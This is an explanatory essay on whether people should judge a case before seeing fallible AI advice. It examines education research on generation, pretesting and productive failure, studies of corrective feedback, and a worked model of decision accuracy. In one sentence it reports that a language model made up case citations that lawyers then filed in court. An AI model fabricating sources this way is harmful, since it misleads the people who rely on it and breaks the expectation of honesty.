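# Judging before seeing fallible AI advice: where the comparison with education fails

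## Why ask people to judge a case before they see the AI's advice?

An AI decision aid is software that offers an answer, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, to a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals, courts, child welfare offices and recruiters use such aids. Often the AI's answer appears together with the case. Some designers instead ask the person to record an answer before seeing the AI's, and then let them revise it. They hope that people who have worked on a case themselves will catch more of the AI's mistakes. They often cite education research showing that trying a problem before being taught the answer can improve learning.

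Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared judging a case before seeing the AI's advice with judging it afterwards. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, read X-rays of 40 dogs. For each image, they went through a list of 33 possible findings, estimating how likely each one was, marking it present or absent, and saying whether they would want a colleague's opinion. An AI tool also estimated the likelihood of each finding and put a red triangle beside any it rated at 60% or more.

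Suppose a dog has a faint mark on one lung, to which the tool gives 70%. Some of the radiologists had the triangles and percentages on the screen as soon as the image opened. They would see the red triangle early and study the mark with the tool's opinion already in mind. The others saw only the image at first, and one of them might dismiss the mark and record "absent". The tool's figures appeared only after the radiologist had made a provisional diagnosis and clicked a button. The radiologist would then see the 70% next to the dismissed finding and could change the entry or leave it. Mars was considering both arrangements for everyday use.

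In an advice-first design, a person can see the AI's advice before recording any answer. In an attempt-first design, the person records an answer before seeing the advice and may then revise it. The literature has no settled names for the two. Fogliato and colleagues call them one-step and two-step workflows, while *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, calls them concurrent and sequential protocols.

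### Two ways to misuse advice

The dispute over the order matters because the AI's advice is sometimes wrong, and the person cannot tell for certain when. Overreliance is adopting the AI's answer when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. Underreliance is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right and one's own is wrong. If the mark on the dog's X-ray is a real finding, the person reading it underrelies on the AI by keeping "absent" as their answer.

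Both terms describe what people do, regardless of how they feel about the tool. A doctor who is short of time may follow a program without trusting it much. Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement with the AI is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Someone who accepts every answer from a tool that is right in 75% of cases will also be right in 75% of cases, but will have overrelied on the tool in the other 25%. In their usage, appropriate reliance requires people to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly.

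A common explanation for overreliance in advice-first designs is anchoring, in which a person's judgment stays too close to a value or answer they saw or stated first. If so, a radiologist who starts from the tool's 70% adjusts too little. An attempt-first design replaces the AI's number with the person's own answer as the starting point, but that answer can act as an anchor too. Fogliato and colleagues collect several reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision: they have already put work into it, contradiction is uncomfortable, and they look for evidence that they were right. Going back also takes effort, because the radiologist must reopen a question about the lung that they had settled. Fogliato and colleagues compare this to resuming a task after an interruption.

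Psychologists have a standard way to measure how far people move. In a judge-advisor experiment, a person (the judge) makes an estimate, receives advice and gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the distance the judge moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance that was there to cover:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge's first estimate is 100, the advice is 200 and the final estimate is 130. The judge has moved 30 of the 100 units between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. Ignoring the advice would give 0, averaging it with the first estimate would give 0.5, and adopting it would give 1.

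Whether 0.3 is too little depends on how accurate the advice is. If the judge and the advisor make independent errors, and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weight is the judge's mean squared error divided by the sum of the judge's and the advisor's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is therefore 0.5. A weight of 0.3 is right only if the advisor's mean squared error is about 2.3 times the judge's. Egocentric discounting means favouring one's own opinion by giving advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. The judge who stops at 130 is discounting if the advisor is equally accurate, but is giving the advice too much weight if the advisor's mean squared error is more than about 2.3 times the judge's.

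Professionals also discount AI advice. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions, so their average performance did not improve.

Researchers need a person's first estimate to calculate weight of advice. If the person sees the AI's advice first, researchers have no record of what they would have answered alone, and can't tell whether the advice changed their answer or merely agreed with it. Asking for a judgment first is therefore useful to researchers whether or not it helps the people making the judgments. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequential protocol, so much of what is known about reliance on AI comes from people who had already committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

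### Other forms of cognitive forcing

Attempt-first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a term for any interface feature that makes people think about a case before they can accept advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a professional who is about to act on habit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. Their premise was that people rarely examine each suggestion, and instead follow or ignore the tool based on a general impression of its competence.

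Participants in that experiment looked at pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI, which picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time, made suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues tried three ways of holding the suggestion back:

- Deciding first. People chose a replacement, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their choice. The hope was that a disagreement would make them curious about the AI's reasons.
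- Waiting. A message announced for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. People were supposed to form a guess of their own in the meantime.
- Advice on request. The suggestion stayed hidden until the person clicked for it. Earlier research had found that unasked-for advice which contradicts a person's first idea can provoke resistance.

If people only have to wait for advice or ask for it, they can still get it without thinking about the case first. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with waiting in an experiment on essay writing with a chatbot. In the main group, the chatbot would not write text until the person's draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. A tutoring version was available from the start, so people had to make an attempt only before getting generated text. A comparison group got the text-writing feature at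 times copied from the main group, regardless of what they had written. Of the 60 people in the comparison group who got the feature before handing in their essays, 38 had not yet written a position with a supporting argument when they got it, and 16 of those 38 had an empty page. A fixed delay also holds up people who have already done their thinking.

When people get AI advice only on request, its effect depends on how often they ask. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) had eight radiology residents score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays with no AI, with AI advice on request, and with the AI integrated into the reading. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who could call up an AI's similarity rating for two faces did so in only 12.6% of cases.

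Forcing can even come after people have seen some of the AI's output. Ghosh and colleagues gave people an AI's plan for a piece of writing and had them look for its unstated assumptions before they could review the draft. This task requires thought but not a competing answer. Attempt-first differs from such milder designs by making people commit to an answer, and that commitment makes egocentric discounting a particular worry.

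### The comparison with education

In its strongest form, the argument from education is that people who try a case first recall what they know about it and find out where that knowledge runs out. When the answer arrives, they read it with a question in mind and know what to do with it. This works even if their attempt fails. Someone who gets the answer at the start has no such question and can accept it without thinking it through. People dislike the extra effort and may feel that it does nothing for them, but that feeling is a poor guide to what they gain.

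The argument for judging first draws on research on learning. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026) lists the expected benefits of pretesting, in which students answer questions on material they have not yet studied. The attempt is expected to activate prior knowledge, reveal gaps and sharpen attention to what comes next, often even when the answers are wrong. Buçinca and colleagues and *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) both discuss the dislike of effort, relying on a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more in active classes but felt that they had learned less.

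Something similar happens at work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had some participants spell out their goals and break down the task before an AI drafted a brief for them. They produced better briefs than the other participants but rated the AI as less helpful. Designers can cite this result when users complain, but with care, because a complaint may be justified. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), several people who had to do extra thinking and writing to get a chatbot's help doubted that the help was worth the effort.

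Several writers on decision aids explicitly make the link to education. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) took the term "cognitive engagement" from the learning sciences, where it refers to the effort students put into understanding a topic. They used it to distinguish people who simply follow an AI from people who check its advice against their own knowledge, and they expected that deciding first would lead people to check the advice and learn something in the process. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same research and warns that assistance that induces overreliance may reduce engagement and learning.

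For chatbots, the favoured comparison is with productive failure, a teaching method in which pupils try to solve a new kind of problem, usually without success, before a teacher shows them how. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) says that unlocking AI only after an independent attempt "mirrors productive failure". *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) uses the method as a guide to when students should get access to a chatbot. It also notes that no study had yet directly investigated how productive failure and generative AI relate, so the comparison rests more on argument than on evidence.

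Doctors who make the comparison with education tend to have their own training in mind. Nguyen (2026), in *Don’t let AI steal your first thought*, describes a trainee who asks an AI for the most likely diagnoses before writing any assessment, and compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot constantly on. Nguyen wants the clinician to reason first and the AI to challenge the result. The medical AI vendor iatroX calls attempt-first questioning "the generation effect applied to diagnosis". The generation effect is the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. Some clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, who have long experience of detecting melanoma, have chosen to protect their skills by consulting the AI only after making an initial decision.

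Most of this concerns learning, so the argument needs a further step to reach better decisions. Su and colleagues provide it when they say that people who have formed their own view can use it as a reference for evaluating what the AI produces. If so, the preparation that helps a pupil take in a right answer should also help a professional spot a wrong one. This is plausible, but research on pupils who receive right answers cannot establish it.

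A decision aid may differ from a lesson in four ways. First, a teacher follows the pupil's attempt with an answer that the pupil knows is right, whereas an AI may give a wrong one. Second, a lesson is meant to improve what pupils remember and can do later, while a decision aid is usually meant to help people decide the current case accurately. Third, pupils have little reason to defend a first attempt once the teacher has shown the solution, but professionals who have already formed a view may hold on to it against good advice. Fourth, a textbook solution does not depend on what the pupil wrote, whereas a chatbot that sees the person's answer may adjust its advice to match.

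## What do the education findings show, and what do they depend on?

The argument for judging first rests on experiments about the generation effect, pretesting and productive failure. All three kinds of experiment have shown clear benefits for memory or understanding, but these depend on the material, the learner and what follows the attempt.

### Producing a word instead of reading it

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) tested the common belief that people learn better by doing. Some earlier experiments had let people make up their own words, which might be easier to remember for that reason alone, so Slamecka and Graf designed a task in which everyone would end up with the same words. Some students received cards showing a word and a letter, such as "rapid" and "f", and were told that the missing word was a synonym. They said "rapid, fast" aloud. Other students read both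 words aloud from the card. Other rules called for an opposite, a rhyme, an associated word or another member of the same category.

After 100 cards, the 24 students in the first experiment had to pick out each word when it was shown with two new ones. Those who had produced the words recognised more of them, and were more confident when they were right. Four more experiments gave the same result under other conditions, for example when students did not expect a test or had to recall the words unaided. In the last experiment, which used only rhymes, students recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read.

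In *The generation effect* (2007), Bertsch and colleagues later pooled 86 studies and found that producing material rather than reading it had an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who produced the material did better than about 66% of those who read it. Schindler (2023) reports a similar benefit of 0.41 for learning from longer texts, and extra study time does not explain it.

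Several things weaken the effect. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) showed that it looks larger than it is when the same people produce some words and read others, partly because they pay less attention to the words they only read. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) note that when one group produces a whole list and another reads it, the two groups often recall equally many words, and sometimes the readers recall more. Producing words helps people remember each word but disrupts their memory for the order. Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) say that in arithmetic, the advantage of producing answers depends on the strategies people use to retrieve them.

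Psychologists still disagree about the mechanism. Slamecka and Graf ruled out extra practice, because both groups said every word once. They also doubted that producing a word makes people think harder about its meaning, since rhymes worked as well as synonyms. Hirshman and Bjork argued that producing a word strengthens both the memory of the word itself and its link to the cue. In 2020, *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, by McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, assessed seven prominent theories against 1,653 estimates from 310 experiments.

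The main limitation for attempt-first designs is that these students almost always succeeded. In the first experiment, the median error rate was 6%, and Slamecka and Graf left the wrong answers out of the scoring. Producing a word also helped students remember that word, but in a recognition test with rhymes it did not help them remember the cue word printed beside it. Experiments in which people answer wrongly are needed to show whether an attempt helps them remember a right answer that someone else then supplies, because the generation effect alone gives no reason to expect this.

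### Guessing before reading the answer

In *The Pretesting Effect*, Richland, Kornell and Kao (2009) gave 63 undergraduates a two-page text about a painter who lost his colour vision after a brain injury. Some students spent two minutes answering five questions on the text before seeing it, such as what doctors call this kind of colour blindness, and then read for eight minutes. The others read for the full ten minutes. The first group got 5% of their early answers right, and Richland and colleagues excluded those answers from the analysis. On a test straight after reading, these students got 75% of the questions they had earlier missed right, while the students who had only read scored 56%.

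The advantage may have arisen because the questions told students what to look for. Richland and colleagues checked this by printing the key passages in italics or bold for everyone, and the advantage remained. Their fifth experiment added a group who memorised the questions without trying to answer them. That group scored 78% on the final test, against 90% for students who had tried to answer and 63% for those who had only had more time to read, so knowing the questions helped and trying to answer them helped further. In an experiment with a week's delay, students scored 55% after guessing first and 45% after extra reading. The benefit did not reliably extend to questions the students had not attempted.

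*Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning* (2009), by Kornell, Hays and Bjork, reports experiments in which participants were almost certain to guess wrongly. Some guessed the answers to questions about invented facts, such as which treaty ended the "Calumet War". Others guessed which word the experimenters had paired with "whale", where the answer was an unlikely one, "mammal". Participants still learned better when they guessed wrongly and then saw the answer than when they saw the question and answer together.

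Guessing before seeing the right answer may help because searching for an answer brings related ideas to mind, and the learner can then connect the right answer to them. Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012) helped to develop this account. It implies that guessing should help only when the question and answer are related in the learner's mind, so a person who knows nothing relevant would gain little.

The benefit of a failed guess also depends on the learner getting the correct answer afterwards, and sometimes on getting it soon. *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study* (Hays, Kornell and Bjork, 2012) reports that failed guesses at word pairs helped when the answer followed immediately, but generally not when it came later. Richland and colleagues stress that a failed test with no teaching after it probably does little good. They cite work by Marsh and colleagues,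 who tested students on old college-entrance questions without giving them the answers. Undergraduates who had done fairly well on the first test improved on a later one, while weaker undergraduates did not and high-school students got worse.

### Solving a problem before the lesson

Productive failure requires a much larger attempt. *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) reports three experiments. In the first, 74 boys aged 14 and 15 at a school in Singapore had four 55-minute lessons on standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. In one class, which had ordinary teaching, the teacher explained the method and worked through examples, and the pupils then practised in groups of three and did homework.

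The other class spent the first two lessons trying, without help, to devise a formula showing which of three footballers was the most consistent, given the number of goals each had scored in each of 20 years. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) prints the figures, which are carefully chosen so that each player averages 14 goals a year, with a worst year of 9 and a best of 19. Groups that compare averages, or subtract the lowest score from the highest, get a three-way tie and can see for themselves that their method misses something. The standard deviation separates the players, at about 2.4 for the most consistent, 2.6 for the next and 3.4 for the last.

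The groups came up with about seven solutions each, and none found the standard deviation. In the remaining two lessons the teacher compared their solutions with one another and then explained the standard method. Both classes later did equally well at calculating a standard deviation. The class that had tried first was better at comparing sets of data and much better at explaining what was wrong with a faulty measure, which Kapur and Bielaczyc call conceptual insight.

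The researchers attribute the result to a sequence of steps. While trying to solve the problem, pupils recall what they know about averages, graphs and differences, and discover what each can and cannot do. They then know what a good measure has to achieve. When the teacher compares the pupils' formulas with the standard one, they can see why it uses distances from the mean, makes them all positive and divides by the number of years. A pupil who starts with the finished formula may learn to use it without asking why it works this way.

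Two further experiments tested whether an easier method gave the same benefit. In one, the comparison class spent two lessons studying and ranking seven solutions by earlier pupils instead of inventing their own. In the other, the teacher taught first and explained ten important features of the formula.

| What the comparison class did | Conceptual insight out of 10: trying first v comparison | Other clear differences |
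|---|---|---|
| Had ordinary teaching, then practised | 6.1 v 3.0 | Data analysis: 7.4 v 6.0 |
| Ranked other pupils' solutions, then had the lesson | 4.8 v 3.4 | Solving a slightly different problem: 7.5 v 5.1 |
| Had teaching that explained the ten features, then practised | 4.4 v 3.6 | None |

Pupils who invented solutions learned more than pupils who judged someone else's. But most of the advantage disappeared when they were compared with pupils whose teacher explained the reasons behind the formula. The comparisons are also rough, because each condition was a single existing class. And the questions on conceptual insight asked pupils to assess faulty measures, which may have been easier for those who had produced several themselves. Kapur and Bielaczyc cannot fully rule this out, though they point out that the class that ranked solutions had also studied faulty ones.

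*Productive Failure in Learning Math* (Kapur, 2014) provides stronger evidence from two randomised studies. Pupils gained high levels of procedural knowledge whether they tried the problems before or after being taught, but those who tried first did better on concepts and on new kinds of problem. Kapur and Roll also describe a 2012 classroom experiment with 133 pupils, who were tested the next day. Pupils who produced more solutions learned more, although more able pupils may do better at both.

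In 2021 Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons with more than 12,000participants. Kapur and Roll report that trying first improved understanding and the ability to apply it to new problems by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.51. The difference was close to zero for carrying out a procedure. The advantage rose to as much as 0.58 when lessons followed the principles of productive failure closely. It tended to be larger when pupils worked in groups, when there was evidence that they had produced several solutions, and when the teacher built the lesson on those solutions.

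About three quarters of the comparisons concerned mathematics or physics, and Sinha and Kapur wanted more studies of professionals before drawing conclusions about them. In an experiment reported in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving* (Loibl, Tillema and colleagues, 2020), postponing the lesson did not by itself improve students' understanding, and students who had the lesson first were better at the procedure.

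### The case for teaching first

Critics of productive failure mostly start from cognitive load theory. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, perhaps four, but can draw freely on what they have already learned. A beginner who has to work out a method with many connected parts may use up this capacity searching for the method and learn little. A worked example shows how the parts fit together. On this view, beginners should see a complex problem solved before they try one.

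Ashman and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 64 pupils of about ten at an Australian school. The pupils had to decide which light bulbs were the most energy-saving, given the electricity each took in and the light it gave out. The right method is to divide each bulb's light by its electricity and compare the results, but many children choose the brightest bulb. Half the pupils, picked at random, tried the problems for 15 minutes and then had a 25-minute lesson. The rest had the same lesson, in the same room, before trying the problems. Six days later, the pupils who had been taught first scored 0.56 standard deviations higher on similar problems. They also scored higher on less familiar ones, though that difference could have been due to chance.

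In a second experiment, 71 pupils had to calculate the light output from the electricity used and the heat wasted before they could divide. Pupils who were taught first scored about 0.56 standard deviations higher on both kinds of problem than those who tried first. Ashman and colleagues count eight connected elements in the first task and twelve in the second, and argue that trying first may still work for simpler material. But they did not test simpler material, and the extra step hardly changed the lead on similar problems. The experiments are good evidence that teaching first can work better, but weaker evidence that complexity is the reason.

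Kapur and Bielaczyc had already answered the general objection by arguing that the limit on what people can hold in mind applies to new information, and that pupils who invent solutions work largely with things they know. Otherwise it would be hard to explain how beginners could produce seven solutions to an unfamiliar problem.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. For children in the second to fifth grades, Sinha and Kapur's average slightly favoured teaching first, and the Australian pupils were that age. The pupils also worked alone, and because both groups sat through the lesson together, the teacher could not build it around one group's attempts. Supporters of productive failure can fairly call this a poor version of their method, but that reply makes it harder to extend their findings to decision aids. A radiologist who marks a finding "absent" and then sees "70%" has also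 produced one answer, alone, and gets no explanation of where it went wrong.

Chen and Kalyuga (2020), in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first*, suggest that whether instruction or problem-solving should come first depends on the complexity of the material, the kind of knowledge involved and how much the learner already knows. Zhang and Sweller (2024), in *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, treat complexity as depending partly on expertise. An X-ray that overwhelms a first-year student may be simple for a specialist. If they are right, experienced professionals are better candidates for trying first than trainees are, although the argument from education is usually about trainees.

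The question is still open. Suriyaarachchi, Denny and Nanayakkara tried productive failure in beginners' Python lessons in 2025. A blog post about their paper, *productive failure*, quotes their remark on the "infancy" of the method in computing. Costley, Gorbunova and colleagues say it remains unclear how the order of problem-solving and instruction affects cognitive load, so they ran a randomised study with 254 university students (*Problem-solving support and instructional sequence*).

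### What the successful experiments have in common

People who benefited from a failed attempt then received corrective feedback, meaning information that gives the right answer and that the learner knows to be right. Researchers have tested parts of this condition. Marsh and colleagues examined what happens when no answer follows, Hays and colleagues varied the delay before the answer, and Sinha and Kapur compared lessons that built on pupils' attempts with lessons that did not. Kapur told Terada, in an interview for the education site Edutopia, that after the failure a teacher or expert must explain the problem and its solution.

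None of these experiments tested whether the answer has to be right, or whether learners have to know that it is, because both were true throughout. Pupils had no reason to doubt their teacher's formula for standard deviation, for example. The closest to an exception is the experiment on the fictional Calumet War, for which the experimenters made up the "right" answers. Guessing first still helped people remember them. This suggests that an attempt can strengthen memory for the answer that follows, whether or not it is true, but it isn't evidence that the attempt helps people judge whether the answer is true.

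Every experiment also measured learning with a later test that people took without help. The delay before the test ranged from none in most of Richland and colleagues' experiments to a week in one of them. Nobody judged the methods by how well pupils solved the original problem, and on that measure the football task would have favoured teaching first. In Kapur and Bielaczyc's first experiment, all the pupils in the ordinary class could apply the standard deviation to the task correctly, while no group in the class that tried the problem first found the formula before the teacher explained it. Two lessons of failed attempts would not have helped someone who only needed to know which striker was the most consistent.

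Finally, a wrong first answer did no harm. Kapur and Roll advise teachers to tell pupils that struggle is normal and that any answer they can explain is a good one. Sinha and Kapur recorded whether teachers encouraged pupils in this way during the attempt, and found no clear difference in results. But that comparison concerns how safe pupils feel, and none of these experiments varied the actual consequences of a mistake, because no football club was going to act on a pupil's formula. An attempt-first design can make a wrong first answer equally harmless, but only if people abandon that answer when the AI offers a better one.

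## What changes when the answer that follows may be wrong?

A pupil whose formula disagrees with the teacher's knows the formula is wrong and can start looking for the mistake. When a radiologist records a finding as "absent" and the AI rates it as likely, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is mistaken, so the radiologist must first work out whether their own judgment was wrong.

When a person and an AI disagree, the chance that the AI is right depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose every case has two possible answers, the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 380 times, and the AI will be right in 240 of those, or 63%. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, they will disagree 460 times, and the AI will be right in 180 of those, or 39%. A textbook with no mistakes would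 be right in 100% of its disagreements with the person.

### Confident mistakes and trusted corrections

Research on corrective feedback suggests that people give up their own wrong answers surprisingly easily. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006), in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence*, describe an experiment they had published in 2001. People answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and saw the right answer whenever they were wrong. Later they answered some of the questions again. They were most likely to correct the errors they had been most confident about. Among the 23 people with errors at every confidence level, the average correction rate was 61% for low-confidence errors, 81% for medium and 87% for high. Butterfield and Metcalfe had expected confident errors to be the hardest to correct, because the answers people are surest of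 tend to be the strongest in memory.

People are more likely to correct an error after feedback if they were confident in it, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. One explanation is that people are surprised when an answer contradicts something they were sure of, so they pay more attention to it. Butterfield and Metcalfe tested this by playing tones while the right answer was on the screen. People missed more of the tones after a confident error, which suggests that the correction was holding their attention. Familiarity also contributes. Someone who confidently names the wrong capital of Canada probably knows something about Canada and has often heard of the right city. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, found that the effect lasts, though some of the old mistakes come back.

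Surprise helps people learn a correction only if they accept it as one, so attempt-first designs may not fix confident wrong answers when the advice is fallible. A surprising answer is then also a reason to suspect the AI, and often a good one. In Butterfield and Metcalfe's experiment, 89% of high-confidence answers were right. Someone with that record on yes-or-no questions, working with an AI that is right 80% of the time, should expect the AI to be right in only about a third of the cases where it contradicts a confident answer. People should therefore be slower to accept an AI's correction when they are confident in their own answer, even though that confidence makes a teacher's correction more memorable.

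### False feedback and doubted feedback

In *Memory and truth*, Metcalfe and Eich (2019) report five experiments in which some of the feedback was false. Students at Columbia University answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence, and then saw a word in red to learn, which was either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. Metcalfe and Eich later asked them to recall the red word, and then to give the true answer.

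In the first experiment, students who got a question wrong always saw the right answer in red, but nobody told them that it was right. On the final test, they correctly answered 48% of the questions they had originally missed. In the second experiment, another group learned straight away whether each red answer was right, and they correctly answered 66% of the questions they had missed. Students who knew which feedback to trust were also more likely on the final test to have corrected the errors they had been surest of, an advantage that was weak or absent when students did not know.

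False feedback also led students to get questions wrong that they had first answered correctly. In the third experiment, students who had answered correctly and then saw an unlabelled false word gave the right answer on the final test 69% of the time, compared with 99% when the word was true. The gap was smaller in the fourth experiment, which had more questions and more students, at 87% compared with 95%. In the fifth, where students knew that the false words were false, they kept 99% of their right answers.

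Students who had been right at the start were therefore fairly good at resisting false feedback, especially when they had been confident, but students who had been wrong were not. In the fourth experiment, those who had been wrong remembered false words about as often as true ones (54% and 53%). Metcalfe and Eich illustrate the difference with a question about the largest American state east of the Mississippi. Someone who correctly answers "Georgia" and then sees "Texas" can reject "Texas" because it lies west of the river. Someone who answers "Minnesota" may not know where the river runs, and "Texas" then looks like a good correction because it is so big.

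Su and colleagues hoped that people who had formed their own view could use it to evaluate what an AI produces. These results support that hope for people whose view is right, but those people need the AI least. Their protection against wrong advice also seems to come from knowing the geography, which they would still know if the advice came first. Every student in these experiments made an attempt, so the results cannot show that the attempt itself helped.

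People may also doubt feedback that is true. Rich, Van Loon and colleagues (2017), in *Belief in Corrective Feedback for Common Misconceptions*, asked 62 students whether statements such as "bulls are enraged by the color red" were true. Half learned only whether they had been right and what the correct answer was. The others also got an explanation of up to three sentences for each mistake, for example that bulls cannot see red and that they attack because the matador seems threatening. Students who got no explanation rated their belief in the feedback at 49 out of 100 on average, although all of it was correct.

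Among students who received corrections without explanations, the hypercorrection effect reversed. A week later, they had corrected 54% of their low-confidence errors but only 31% of their high-confidence ones. The more confident they had been, the less they tended to believe the correction. With explanations, the figures were 75% and 71%. Adding explanations to AI advice might therefore make people accept more right answers. But every explanation in this study was true, so Rich and colleagues could not test whether plausible explanations would also make people accept more wrong answers.

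### How answering first can raise or lower accuracy

A decision aid has to be judged on how often the final decision is right, which depends on what people do when they and the AI disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this rate. In it, pH is the person's accuracy without help, and pAI is the AI's accuracy. When the person and the AI disagree, H is the share of the AI's right advice that the person adopts, and F is the share of its wrong advice that the person adopts. Underreliance lowers H, and overreliance raises F.

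With two possible answers, every case falls into one of four groups:

- Both are right. This happens in pH × pAI of cases. The person sees agreement and keeps the answer, so the final decision is right.
- The person is right and the AI is wrong, in pH × (1 − pAI) of cases. The final decision is right if the person rejects the advice, which happens in a share 1 − F of these cases.
- The person is wrong and the AI is right, in (1 − pH) × pAI of cases. The final decision is right if the person adopts the advice, which happens in a share H of these cases.
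- Both are wrong. They agree, so the mistake stands.

Adding up the right decisions gives:

final accuracy = pH × pAI + pH × (1 − pAI) × (1 − F) + (1 − pH) × pAI × H

Berger and colleagues' averages over ten datasets of people working with AI advice give realistic values for H and F. People adopted right opposing advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong opposing advice in 80%, so H is 0.34 and F is 0.20. Suppose again that the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. In 560 of 1,000 cases, both are right. The person keeps the right answer in 112 of the 140 cases where only the person is right, and adopts the AI's answer in about 82 of the 240 cases where only the AI is right. That makes 754 right decisions, or about 75%, which is five percentage points better than the person would do alone but worse than the 80% they would get by accepting all the AI's advice.

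If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the person and the AI are both right in 420 of 1,000 cases. The person also keeps 224 right answers when the AI is wrong, and the AI's corrections add about 61. The total is 705, or about 71%, which is slightly better than the person alone and much better than the AI alone. Reluctance to change one's mind is useful protection against a poor AI, though it also keeps people from benefiting fully from a good one.

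Now suppose that asking people to answer first makes them more reluctant, so that both H and F are lower than they would be if the advice came first. The fall in F saves some right answers, and the fall in H loses some corrections. Answering first pays only if it saves more than it loses:

pH × (1 − pAI) × fall in F > (1 − pH) × pAI × fall in H

With the 80% AI, the fall in F applies to 140 cases in 1,000 and the fall in H to 240, so accuracy improves only if F falls by more than about 1.7 times as much as H (240 ÷ 140). With the 60% AI, the threshold is only about 0.64 times (180 ÷ 280). In general, the break-even ratio is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. An AI that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and the person's odds are about 2.3 to 1, so the ratio is again about 1.7.

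Better AI makes the condition much harder to meet. The table keeps the person's accuracy at 70%.

| AI is right in | Person wrong, AI right, per 1,000 cases | Person right, AI wrong, per 1,000 cases | Final accuracy if H = 0.34 and F = 0.20 | Break-even: fall in F ÷ fall in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180 | 280 | 70.5% | 0.64 |
| 70% | 210 | 210 | 72.9% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 240 | 140 | 75.4% | 1.7 |
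| 90% | 270 | 70 | 77.8% | 3.9 |
| 95% | 285 | 35 | 79.0% | 8.1 |

An AI that is right 95% of the time makes few mistakes for a person to catch. Someone with an F of 0.20 adopts wrong advice in place of a right answer only 7 times in 1,000 cases. A design that prevented all seven mistakes would have no net benefit if it also lowered H from 0.34 to about 0.315. Preventing these mistakes matters more when the person has more expertise. For a specialist who is right 90% of the time, the break-even ratio with an 80% AI is only 0.44.

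The effect of answering first also depends on how it lowers the two uptakes. It could make people better at telling good advice from bad, or just warier of all advice. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell a signal from noise. On their measure, someone who told right advice from wrong as well as the people in the ten datasets did, but had no general leaning for or against advice, would adopt about 58% of right opposing advice and 42% of wrong. If answering first only added wariness and lowered those figures to 34% and 20%, F would have fallen by about 0.9 times as much as H. Accuracy would rise from 69% to 71% with the 60% AI but drop from 78% to 75% with the 80% AI. When the AI is better than the person, answering first therefore has to make people better judges of the advice, because extra caution of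 this kind is not enough.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the attempt leaves pH unchanged. pH is the accuracy of the recorded first answers in an attempt-first design, and the accuracy people would have had alone in an advice-first design. If having to commit to an answer makes people look harder at the case, pH rises, and final accuracy may rise too, even if H and F move in the wrong direction. If the extra step tires people or makes them hurry, pH may fall.

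The calculation also simplifies by assuming that the person and the AI make mistakes independently. A blurred X-ray is hard for both the radiologist and the AI. Berger and colleagues took cases where one person had disagreed with the AI and tested a second person on them without advice. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong, so people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. Shared mistakes reduce the number of cases where only the AI is right and the number where only the person is right by the same amount, which pushes the break-even ratio further from 1. If each number fell by 40 in 1,000 in the example with the 80% AI, the counts would be 200 and 100 and the ratio would be 2.

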